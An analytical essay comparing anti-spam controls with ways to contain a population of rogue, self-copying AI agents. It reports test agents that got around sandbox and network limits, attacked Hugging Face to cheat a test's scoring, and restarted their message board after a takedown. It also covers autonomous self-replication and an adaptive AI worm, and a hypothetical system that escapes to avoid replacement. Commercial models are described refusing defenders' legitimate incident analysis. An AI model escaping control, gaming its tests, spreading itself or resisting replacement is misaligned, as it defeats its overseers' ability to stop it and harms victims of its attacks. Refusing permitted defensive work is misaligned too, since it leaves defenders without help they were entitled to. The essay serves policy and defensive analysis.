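Attackers seem to use the models mainly to polish their writing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than human-written ones. Attackers also appeared to test several versions of the same message to see which did best, as legitimate marketers do.

AI has not caused a surge in spam. Spam was still about 45 percent of email in 2025, when machines were writing half of it. This is probably because writing was already a tiny part of the cost per message. The Storm botnet, for example, sent hundreds of millions of messages from a handful of templates. A tool that makes writing cheaper therefore saves a bulk spammer very little. It saves more in fraud that needs a different message for each victim, but AI wrote a much smaller share of those messages.

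### Does AI-written spam work better?

The Barracuda study can't show whether AI helps spam get past filters, because it examined only messages that Barracuda had caught. Direct tests give mixed results.

When researchers had a language model reword known spam, the SpamAssassin filter accepted up to 73.7 percent of the messages. When they replaced words using a dictionary instead, it accepted at most 0.4 percent. Rewording with the model cost 0.17 cents per message, or $1,700 per million, which is about 20 times what spammers once charged to deliver a million messages. But a spammer could send each version to a thousand people, so a million messages would require only a thousand versions, at a cost of $1.70.

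Teesside University researchers tested Yahoo, Gmail and Outlook with 63 phishing emails they had generated with GPT-4. Yahoo blocked 90 percent of them, but Gmail let 86 percent through and Outlook 96 percent. The sample is very small, and the test alone doesn't show whether the filters would have done better against phishing written by people. It also provides little evidence about mass campaigns, where a provider can compare many copies and learn from many user reports. In Virus Bulletin's test of May 2026, well after AI-written spam had become common, commercial filters still caught at least 99.4 percent of nearly 98,000 spam messages.

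The difference is probably that the filters examine the sender as well as the text. A language model can change every word of a message, but it can't give the sender a good reputation or make a botnet's address look trustworthy. Asaf Cidon, the Columbia professor who worked on the Barracuda study, told Shein for *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025) that AI-written spam was nothing to worry about as long as it remained text.

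Czybik and colleagues tested whether AI-written messages fool more people. Their test included about 7,700 people at a university and was part of its phishing awareness training. They compared generic messages with ones that a language model had tailored to each person using public information.

| Message | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person or by AI | 3.9% |
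| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

AI made no difference to generic phishing. People were still much better at personalising messages, but they would take far too long to personalise thousands, which AI could do for about 3 cents each.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) found no such gap between AI and human experts. Messages written entirely by AI got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same as messages by human experts, while generic messages got 12 percent. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Czybik and colleagues used only free models they could run on their own machines and described their result as a lower bound. Neither experiment used the much stronger models of late 2026, so any remaining gap is probably smaller than the one Czybik and colleagues found.

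By the same numbers, tailoring 100 messages costs $3 and brings about six more clicks, so each extra click costs roughly 50 cents. In the Storm experiment, 10,522 visits led to 28 sales worth about $49 each to the spammer, so each visit was worth 13 cents. A pill seller would therefore have lost money on personalised messages. A criminal hoping for $123,000, the average loss from business email compromise, would profit even if only one click in 200,000 succeeded.

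So far, AI accounts for a small part of the reported damage. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. The average loss in these complaints was around $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The true number of cases involving AI must be higher, because victims often can't tell that a machine wrote the message.

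### What defenders gained

Email providers use the same technology. Google, for example, added a language model to Gmail in 2024. An earlier example is RETVec, a program that recognises words by what they look like, so it treats "V1agra" and "Viagra" as nearly the same word. According to Ars Technica, Google found that RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent and cut its false positive rate by 19.4 percent. These numbers are more informative than most company figures because they cover both missed spam and legitimate email marked as spam.

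General-purpose models can also recognise phishing without special training. Heiding tested five, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detected 97.25 percent of the phishing emails in the larger of two collections without flagging any legitimate ones. Newer models in other studies wrongly flagged between 1.5 and 10 percent of legitimate English mail, so the lack of false alarms in Heiding's test was probably due partly to the choice of messages.

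Spammers and filters seem to have kept pace with each other, judging by how much spam reaches the inbox. Google said in 2017 that Gmail stopped 99.9 percent of spam and phishing, and *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (Google, 2025) gave the same figure for phishing and malware. Google has never published the data behind the figure, so rounding could hide a modest change in either direction.

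Eight months after that statement, two members of Google's security staff published an article on AI-powered scams. *Why AI-powered cyber fraud is winning* (Kaganovich and Stone, 2026) warns that criminals can now automate their research on victims and that clumsy, easily recognised scams are a thing of the past. The two accounts are compatible, because even if Gmail blocks 99.9 percent of unwanted messages, as many as 15 million a day could reach its users, and fraudsters need only a few convincing ones to succeed.

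## Which anti-spam controls would work against rogue AI?

Several anti-spam controls would help, but none looks sufficient against an agent that can copy itself to other machines. While a company holds the only copy of an agent's model, it can stop the agent completely. Once copies exist elsewhere, defenders would depend on finding them quickly and making computing power harder to get. An agent needs a powerful computer for as long as it runs, whereas a spammer could once pay less than $80 to have a million messages sent.

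No published study seems to have tested anti-spam methods on rogue agents, so the comparison below is an argument by analogy. The evidence about AI comes mainly from one real incident and two sets of laboratory experiments, all from 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to. AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions.

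METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. The attackers seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The agents got into several of Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion, removed the attackers' access and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets. But when the company published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents they were.

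OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the main intrusion began. By then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

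The agents had acted outside human control, but these weights had stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout, so the agents had not become a population that could survive OpenAI switching those machines off.

An earlier countermeasure had failed much as early botnet takedowns did when they removed the command servers but left the computers infected. At the start of July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the software that the agents were misusing, which also erased their message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests with the same model, and by 8 July the agents had another message board.

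### Agents that copy themselves

Air, Volkov and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could take the step that OpenAI's agents did not (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). They told each agent to break into a second computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

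| Model | Released | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |

The percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, copied itself.

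In another test, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

The conditions were easy, because each target had no security software and a deliberate weakness that the agents knew where to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. But Air and colleagues note that large transfers of model files are routine at organisations that work with AI. A transfer would therefore be less conspicuous there than in an ordinary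 office, and those organisations are also the most likely to have machines that can run a copy.

The experiment also measured what agents can do when told to, not what they do unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025, although agents' success rate on the skills involved had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years.

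In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Older worms carried a fixed list of attacks, so installing the right security updates stopped them. This one used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack on each machine. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62 percent.

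Every machine on that network had at least one known weakness, none had antivirus software, and each could reach all the others. The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. But the worm used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. The result shows that an AI-driven worm can work, but not how far one would spread through well-defended networks.

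### What it costs to keep an agent running

A spammer pays once for each message, and a message that has reached an inbox can still lead to a sale after the spammer's computer is off. An AI agent costs money every hour it runs, and it stops working when its computer is off.

Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. At the price quoted in the Storm study, $24 would have bought about 300,000 spam messages. One of the larger models they tested needs two more powerful GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour.

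Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for an agent to support itself:

expected income ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + failed attempts

There is little evidence that agents can meet this condition for long. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover a week's GPU rent at $1 an hour ($168) but not at $2 an hour ($336). They also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects. Agents have become much more capable since, so that figure is probably out of date.

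Competition could still keep rogue AIs' income low. A reader commenting on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post about a future internet full of self-funding agents, argued that companies buy computing and electricity in bulk, so they can start another AI worker for less than an independent agent must earn to keep running. The argument is strong for lawful work but weaker for crimes that companies won't commit, though the same reader expected organised criminals to have similar advantages of scale.

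The rent also limits how many rogue agents can support themselves. If they could together earn $1 million a day, they could rent about 42,000 GPUs at $24 a day each, or half as many at $48. Each GPU might run several agents, but raising the price of computing or reducing what agents can earn would still shrink their population.

Stolen computing power removes this limit. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on the machines it infected, so each new copy cost the attacker nothing, as with botnets. The new limit is the number of suitable machines that agents can break into. A spam botnet could use almost any home computer, but the worm needed at least some machines with powerful GPUs. Air and colleagues note that few servers exposed to the internet have them, although the number is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

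### Four controls compared

The table compares four controls on agents, using the questions from the study of spammers' banks. The figure of 30 to 60 minutes comes from Air and colleagues' experiments, and the other times are rough judgements.

| Control | What the agent needs | Who controls it | Time to replace it | Who suffers from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Services that accept its requests | Websites, network operators, model companies | Minutes for a new address | Users of lawful agents, security staff |
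| Identity and reputation | Accounts that others trust | Platforms and whoever issues identities | Minutes if stolen, weeks or more if earned | Newcomers, people who need anonymity |
| Shutdown | A machine that can run its model | Model companies, cloud companies, machine owners | 30 to 60 minutes for a small model, probably much longer for the largest | Other customers |
| Cutting off money | Funds, unless it steals computing | Banks, currency exchanges, sellers of computing | Minutes for a cryptocurrency wallet | Lawful customers who pay the same way |

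### Filtering agents' traffic

Spam filters learn from huge numbers of similar messages that users have labelled. A rogue agent may never do the same thing twice, and lawful agents also do much of what it does, such as opening accounts or renting servers. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) points out that agents choose their steps as they go, so nobody can list all their possible actions in advance.

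Rogue agents would probably also be rare among all agents, which makes false positives a serious problem. Suppose that 100 out of a million agents are rogue, and that a filter blocks 99 percent of them and 0.1 percent of the rest. It would block 99 rogue agents and about 1,000 lawful ones, so about nine in ten of the agents it blocked would be lawful.

Blocking some lawful agents by mistake might still be worthwhile. In email, blocking a legitimate message is usually worse than letting spam through, but missing a rogue agent may be worse than blocking a lawful one. If it did 99 times as much harm, a defender following the rule for setting a spam filter's threshold would block any agent with more than a 1 percent chance of being rogue. The defender could reduce the harm to lawful agents by pausing suspicious ones while somebody checks them, as Gmail delays mail from a sender whose volume jumps.

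The Hugging Face incident included both a successful detection and a false positive. The company's monitoring used a language model to sort security alerts, and detected the intrusion by connecting several of them. But when staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. This delayed the victim, while the attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It advised defenders to have their own model ready, but did not conclude that model companies should drop their safeguards.

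A model's own refusals are another, unreliable filter. In Air and colleagues' main test, the largest Qwen model refused 62 percent of the time, but whether it refused depended on how the researchers described the task. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also retrain it not to refuse.

Limits on what each machine can reach, similar to the blocks that stop home computers from delivering mail directly, seem more promising because they don't require anyone to recognise an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that dividing networks into separate parts, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and installing security updates would still interrupt a worm like Guan and colleagues'. That worm took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than older worms could take, because it had to consult its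 model hundreds of times for each target. Defenders therefore have some time to react, but they will have less as models and chips get faster.

### Identity and reputation

Email authentication establishes which domain is responsible for a message, so a domain that sends spam damages its own reputation. Tang and Saadé, whose work Microsoft funded, recommend a similar system for AI agents. Services would record an agent's identity, who authorised it and what it may do, and could withdraw that permission if its behaviour changed.

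A system like this might have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. But the agents used other people's credentials, so a simple identity check could have pointed to those people instead. Spam from a hijacked account can similarly appear to come from the account's owner.

Reputation could work better against rogue AI if cloud companies used it to ration computing. A cloud company could copy webmail's sending limits by letting a new customer rent only one GPU for the first month. An agent that wanted 10,000 GPUs would need to open 10,000 accounts or wait for its limit to rise. Honest start-ups would have to wait too, unless they could prove who they were. Cloud companies would also need to adopt the limit widely, because an agent could go to a company that didn't apply it.

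Some developers want agents to have reputations that aren't tied to any human. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes storing agents' identities and performance records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs. An agent with a good record would have a reason to behave, because it would lose business by cheating. But an agent could build up trust and then exploit it for one large fraud, as spammers do with new domains, and no central authority could withdraw its identity afterwards.

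### Shutdown by model and cloud companies

Shutdown is very effective against an agent that runs on a commercial model such as Claude or GPT, because only the model's owner and its chosen partners have the weights. The agent may have money and online accounts, but it can't run without those companies' computers. OpenAI's difficulty in July was noticing what its agents were doing. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in early July didn't know about the board or its significance. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could end it.

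An agent with its own copy of a model is much harder to stop. A cloud company can switch off a machine moments after learning what is on it, but the copies in Air and colleagues' chain were spread across three cloud companies and four countries. Investigators would have to find every machine and get help from every company, and perhaps from a hostile government.

According to Qu and colleagues, a population of agents persists if new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones. That requires each copy to produce, on average, at least one more before somebody shuts it down.

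An agent that tries to copy itself once an hour and succeeds a third of the time, roughly as Qwen3.6-27B did, makes a new copy every three hours on average. To stop the population from growing, defenders would have to find and remove a typical copy within three hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which is long enough for each copy to make 80 more. But in the experiment the agent already knew where its target was. Outside the laboratory, finding a vulnerable machine with a suitable GPU would probably be the slowest step. If that took 20 days, the population would shrink even if defenders took 10 days to detect each copy. Nobody has measured this search time, so the experiments don't show whether defenders could keep the population from growing.

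Takedowns would also have a weaker immediate effect than they had on botnets, because a copied agent carries its own model and can keep planning without a command server. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm had no central point that defenders could disable. However, infected devices without a GPU relied on those that had one, so disabling a GPU machine could stop several others from working unless they found a replacement.

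Computing meets the three tests of a chokepoint for some agents but not others. All agents need it, and the largest models require specialised equipment that few companies provide and that would be slow to replace. A small model, however, can run on a single GPU rented from any of many suppliers, and in the experiments it moved within an hour. For such an agent, a computer is more like a spammer's web server than a pill seller's bank account. Air and colleagues add that their smaller models could run on high-end home computers, which would put them beyond the reach of any cloud company.

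*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a further obstacle: some developers now place agents on networks of independently owned computers, inside sealed hardware that prevents even the developer from reading the agent's secret keys or inspecting its work. The paper claims that nobody involved can stop such an agent. This is overstated, since the owner of any one machine can still unplug it, but the owner may not know what the machine is running, and the agent may be able to rent time on another.

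Mistaken shutdowns would mostly hurt customers who had nothing to do with the rogue AI. A cloud company that suspends the wrong account may take an innocent business offline, and one that disconnects a whole data centre, as McColo's suppliers did, cuts off every customer in it. Even a justified shutdown can be disruptive. After the July incident, OpenAI delayed training its most advanced models.

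### Cutting off money

Complaints to card networks worked against counterfeit software because few banks would serve the sellers. An AI agent has no legal identity, so it can't easily open a bank account. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-funding agents to use cryptocurrency, which anyone with the right secret key can spend. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a bank's approval, and nobody can close it.

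An agent still has to spend the money somewhere. The closest equivalent to a spammer's bank may be a company that sells computing for cryptocurrency, and Qu and colleagues name several services that already accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models. Governments could require these companies to identify their customers and refuse funds linked to known rogue agents. Test purchases, which exposed the pill sellers' banks, could show which companies were not checking. Lawful customers who prefer cryptocurrency would lose some privacy, and some would probably lose service by mistake.

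Many early self-funding agents may also have a human who profits from them. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements in which an agent shares its earnings with them. If all the copies shared one wallet, withdrawing the money could stop them all from paying for computing. Police can also look for a developer who collects the profits, as they looked for the people behind Spamit.

Payment controls can't stop an agent that steals its computing, and they might encourage theft. When card payments became difficult, pill shops couldn't get their customers to switch to Bitcoin, and sales fell. But a rogue agent that runs out of money doesn't need customers if it can break into another GPU machine. Payment controls would therefore have to be combined with better computer security.

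### Dean Ball's proposal

In 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed combining several of these controls. Ball co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July as head of Strategic Futures, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that the job involves shaping the company's policy on advanced AI and its internal governance. In August Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, also listed him as a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, has a commercial interest in how governments regulate agents.

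Ball borrows Qu and colleagues' term "self-sovereign" for agents that fund themselves and that no single party can switch off. He thinks they are inevitable and that some will be useful and law-abiding. He calls only the harmful ones rogue, whereas a rogue AI population as defined earlier includes every agent outside human control, however well it behaves.

Ball's plan starts with permanent identifiers. An agent that works for a person would carry an identifier that leads back to that person, who would also need one. A self-sovereign agent would have its own identifier. It could work, earn money and buy computing as long as it obeyed the law, though Ball would still restrict some activities, such as buying property or operating heavy machinery. If it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen.

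Unlike a ban, this plan gives agents a lawful path. Ball argues that agents shut out of honest work would turn to crime, and compares a total ban to the war on drugs. Experience with payments partly supports his argument. The ban on online pharmacies hit honest Canadian ones hardest, while dishonest ones lied about their business. A ban on self-sovereign agents would likewise be easiest to enforce against those that identified themselves truthfully.

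But an agent that expects to gain more from a single large theft than from years of honest work has little reason to protect its record of good behaviour. The lawful path would also give agents more income, which would cover the rent for more of them. The plan might therefore reduce the harm each agent does while increasing the number of agents.

An agent could also evade blacklisting by starting a fresh copy under a new identifier, much as a spammer buys a new domain. Ball suggests attaching the identifier to the whole model or model family. If enough copies of a model committed crimes, businesses would refuse all its self-sovereign copies. He hopes this would also encourage AI systems that help build new models to make their successors behave. It would make identifiers harder to replace, but it would punish well-behaved copies for the crimes of others, just as blocklisting a shared mail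 server punishes its legitimate users. The owner of an open-weight copy could also alter it and present it as a different model.

Freezing assets is practical only when a company holds them. A bank or a currency exchange can block an account, but nobody can freeze cryptocurrency that an agent controls with its own key. Businesses can decline to accept it, but they have to know where it came from and care enough to refuse it.

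The identifiers for humans raise a privacy objection. *Soulbinding Like a State*, an essay on digital identity, questions whether any such system can be "acceptably non-dystopian", and links the idea to rulers' old wish to count and locate their subjects. A register that can trace every agent to its owner can also trace much of what the owner does online. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech and suggests that a website could confirm that users are human without learning who they are. He would not let anonymous accounts use large amounts of computing. That narrower rule would preserve much of the plan's value, because every agent needs computing, and it would affect far fewer people than a universal identifier.

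Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system, and doubts that the US government could do it alone. Email's identity standards spread faster once the largest providers began to require them. The large cloud companies could apply similar pressure by refusing to rent GPUs to unidentified customers, but they have no control over stolen machines or powerful computers in people's homes.

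## When would tolerating a rogue AI population be reasonable?

Tolerance would be reasonable for agents that are weak, do limited damage and can't achieve much more by working together, as long as governments could still remove them if they became more dangerous. It would be unreasonable for agents that could cause an irreversible disaster, because even a tiny chance of disaster per agent adds up over many agents and years.

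Tolerance here means suppression, without paying whatever it took to remove the last agent.

### The case for tolerance

The strongest argument for tolerance is that elimination may be impossible. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates the release of AI models that can run and copy themselves without human help as "almost impossible" to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI development, uses these facts to argue against building dangerous models, but once such models are loose, they are also reasons to tolerate the models.

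Finding the computers would also be hard. An agent with money could pay people to buy gaming GPUs in shops or create a fake start-up to order them. It could split its operation into hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one would reveal little about the rest. Limiting the size of such an operation is more realistic, because a larger one needs more chips and attracts more attention. Qu and colleagues conclude that control by governments and cloud companies "affects prevalence, not existence".

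Many of the agents might also do little harm. Barnett accepts that some self-copying systems could spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale damage. If a few agents did most of the harm, as spear phishing does in email, defenders could concentrate on those few.

A variation on "AI 2027", a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress, shows how such a policy might work. AI systems begin copying themselves without permission in mid-2026, and governments go after the most harmful ones first. The policy seems adequate while the agents are weak. Then, in October 2027, a far more capable system escapes after discovering its developer's plan to replace it with a safer one. The story illustrates how a stronger agent could make a policy designed for weak ones inadequate, though it is not evidence that the copying or the escape will happen.

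Dean Ball's argument that a total ban would push agents into crime also favours tolerance. But Qu and colleagues expect that an agent trying to maximise its income may find that illegal work pays better and drift towards it, even if its developer never intended this. Letting agents work legally would therefore keep them out of crime only if legal work paid nearly as well, or if their training made them unwilling to commit crimes.

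Finally, the case for tolerance depends on how much risk the rogue agents add. If criminals already run a million copies of the same model, another 1,000 copies that nobody controls may make little difference, and removing them would leave most of the danger. This argument is much weaker if the rogue agents are more capable than the criminals' copies, or if they pursue aims that no criminal would share.

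### What the most extreme measures could achieve

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts. It assumes the worst case, an AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers only measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

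The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then the AI might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's strength tenfold. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need in order to keep fighting, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

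The second is to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to disable the top level of the Domain Name System, because nine of the 12 organisations that run it have their headquarters there. Most name lookups would then fail after about a day. But a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead, so this might harm people more than the AI. Cutting the physical connections would be harder, because the world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping it. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would only contain the AI, and that people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

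The third measure is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under human control might also prevent it from winning. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but also highly speculative.

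Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention especially important, and that governments should plan a joint response before a crisis. These conclusions support tolerance only where the alternative is a desperate global measure. They don't show that a small population would be impossible to remove, because the paper leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre. If anything, they are a reason to act before the agents spread.

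Containment would also leave a problem familiar from botnets, which their operators could recover if the computers stayed infected. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting restrictions before removing a hostile AI "resets the clock" to where it was. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent when governments seem to be relaxing their controls. Nobody has seen an agent do this, but the scenario shows why a quiet period might not mean that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher notes that keeping some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely is one sure remedy, but it would be an extremely expensive form of suppression.

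### Are the harms small and separate?

Most spam emails do little harm, and the harm from one doesn't depend on the others. One more pill advertisement that gets past a filter wastes only a few seconds of someone's time and doesn't make the other advertisements any worse.

The same could be true of weak agents that write junk articles or commit petty fraud. It is less likely to be true of agents that cooperate, because they can combine their work to do things that none of them could do alone. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, shared what they found as they went. Spammers also worked together, but mostly to send more of the same messages.

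Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves.

| | Not yet established | Widespread or deeply established |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited ability** | A "nuisance rogue", which may resist shutdown but is not hard to contain | A swarm of modest agents, hard to remove because they are everywhere and keep copying themselves |
| **High ability** | A recent escape, dangerous but still dependent on machines that defenders can identify | An entrenched rogue AI, which has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or property |

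The swarm is most like spam, and tolerating it might be reasonable if its members stayed weak. Tolerating a recent escape by a highly capable system would be a serious mistake, because defenders may have little time before it establishes itself elsewhere.

A swarm may not stay weak, however. A spam message can't improve after someone sends it, but an agent could download and run a better open-weight model if its hardware were powerful enough. A government that decided to tolerate a swarm would therefore have to reconsider whenever a much stronger model became available.

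### Would the agents quit when they stopped making money?

Many spammers would stop if spam no longer paid, so defenders could reduce spam without finding each sender. Some AI agents face similar financial pressure. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, AI agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study of the platform that documents both survival and extinction under market pressure. Qu and colleagues add that most such agents rely on a single source of income, usually selling novelty cryptocurrencies, so one change in a platform's rules can ruin them.

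But an agent can survive going broke. A person who gives up spamming usually has to find other work, whereas an agent's files can be stored on a disk at almost no cost until conditions improve. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could support itself by earning money only occasionally. It could also steal the computing power it can no longer afford.

Losing money deters an agent even less when it has a goal other than profit. An agent released with instructions to keep itself running for as long as possible, or to damage a political opponent, has no reason to abandon its goal because the work is unprofitable, though a lack of money for computing might slow it down. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that keep the goals their developers gave them, and say that agents able to change their own goals would raise different and poorly understood problems.

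Suppression could also change which agents remain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that replication could produce AI systems "optimized for survival and spread". Defenders would catch careless and conspicuous agents first, while those that hid well or copied themselves quickly would leave more descendants. The number of agents might therefore stay the same while the population became harder to control. Spam changed in a similar way, as easily recognised messages gave way to fewer, more carefully written ones. Pursuing the most harmful agents first has the same weakness, because an agent that has done no harm yet may be harmless or just waiting to act.

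### Could potential victims protect themselves?

A company that buys a better spam filter gets less spam, even if nobody else does anything. Companies can also partly protect themselves from rogue AI on their own, by installing security updates, dividing their networks and requiring a second person to approve large payments. Gruetzemacher suggests stronger protections for essential services, such as physical controls that let people shut down energy equipment quickly, and hardware that rejects commands from an automated system without proper authorisation. These protections would rely on physical and mathematical limits rather than on outwitting the AI.

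The Effective Altruism Forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* gives another reason for this approach, arguing that defences that could stop a very powerful AI from doing harm would also protect people against criminals and hostile governments using similar systems. Better protection is therefore worth having whether or not governments decide to tolerate rogue agents.

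However, no protection that people choose for themselves covers everything. A careful company can keep an agent out of its own network, but it can't stop the agent from attacking the local hospital or power station. If an agent helped somebody release a dangerous virus, even the most cautious people could catch it. In email, poorly protected domains helped keep spam profitable, but their weakness rarely put other people's lives at risk.

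### Could defenders correct their mistakes?

When a spam filter makes a mistake, somebody can usually correct it. The recipient can retrieve the message from the junk folder, the sender can try again, and the provider can use millions of small errors to work out what to fix and retrain the filter.

The difference in harm between a false alarm and a missed detection is greater for rogue agents than for spam. A cloud company that suspends an innocent customer can restore the account and pay compensation. If it misses a capable agent that then copies itself to many other machines, the company may never get another chance to stop it.

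Even a company monitoring its own agents could miss a rogue one. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to detect each one. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often real misbehaviour goes unnoticed. But a developer can see far more of its own agents' activity than outsiders could see of an escaped agent's.

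Somebody must also have the authority to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that keep running elsewhere. Others may still be able to trace the agents' actions to that organisation, but nobody has the power to shut them down everywhere. The paper recommends that organisations limit in advance how many copies an agent can make and how much it can spend. Those limits help only while the agent stays in a system that enforces them.

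### How small chances add up

Suppose that there are always 1,000 rogue agents, because new ones replace those that defenders remove. Each has the same small chance, p, of causing an irreversible disaster in any year, and the chances are independent, meaning that what one agent does has no effect on the others. The chance of at least one disaster among N agents over t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

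For 1,000 agents over ten years, the exponent is 10,000.

| Yearly chance for each agent | Chance of a disaster in ten years with 1,000 agents | Number of agents that would keep the ten-year chance at about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10 |

These probabilities are only illustrations, because nobody knows the true value of p. That uncertainty is itself a problem, because a government that thought one in a million and one in 10,000 were equally likely should put the chance of disaster over the decade at about 32 percent, nearly all of it from the one-in-10,000 case.

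Waiting would not settle which figure is right. Even at one in 10,000, the decade has a 37 percent chance of passing without a disaster. By Bayes' rule, ten years without one would move even odds to only about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the safer figure. A large email provider, by contrast, can learn quickly from millions of mistakes, none of which is a disaster.

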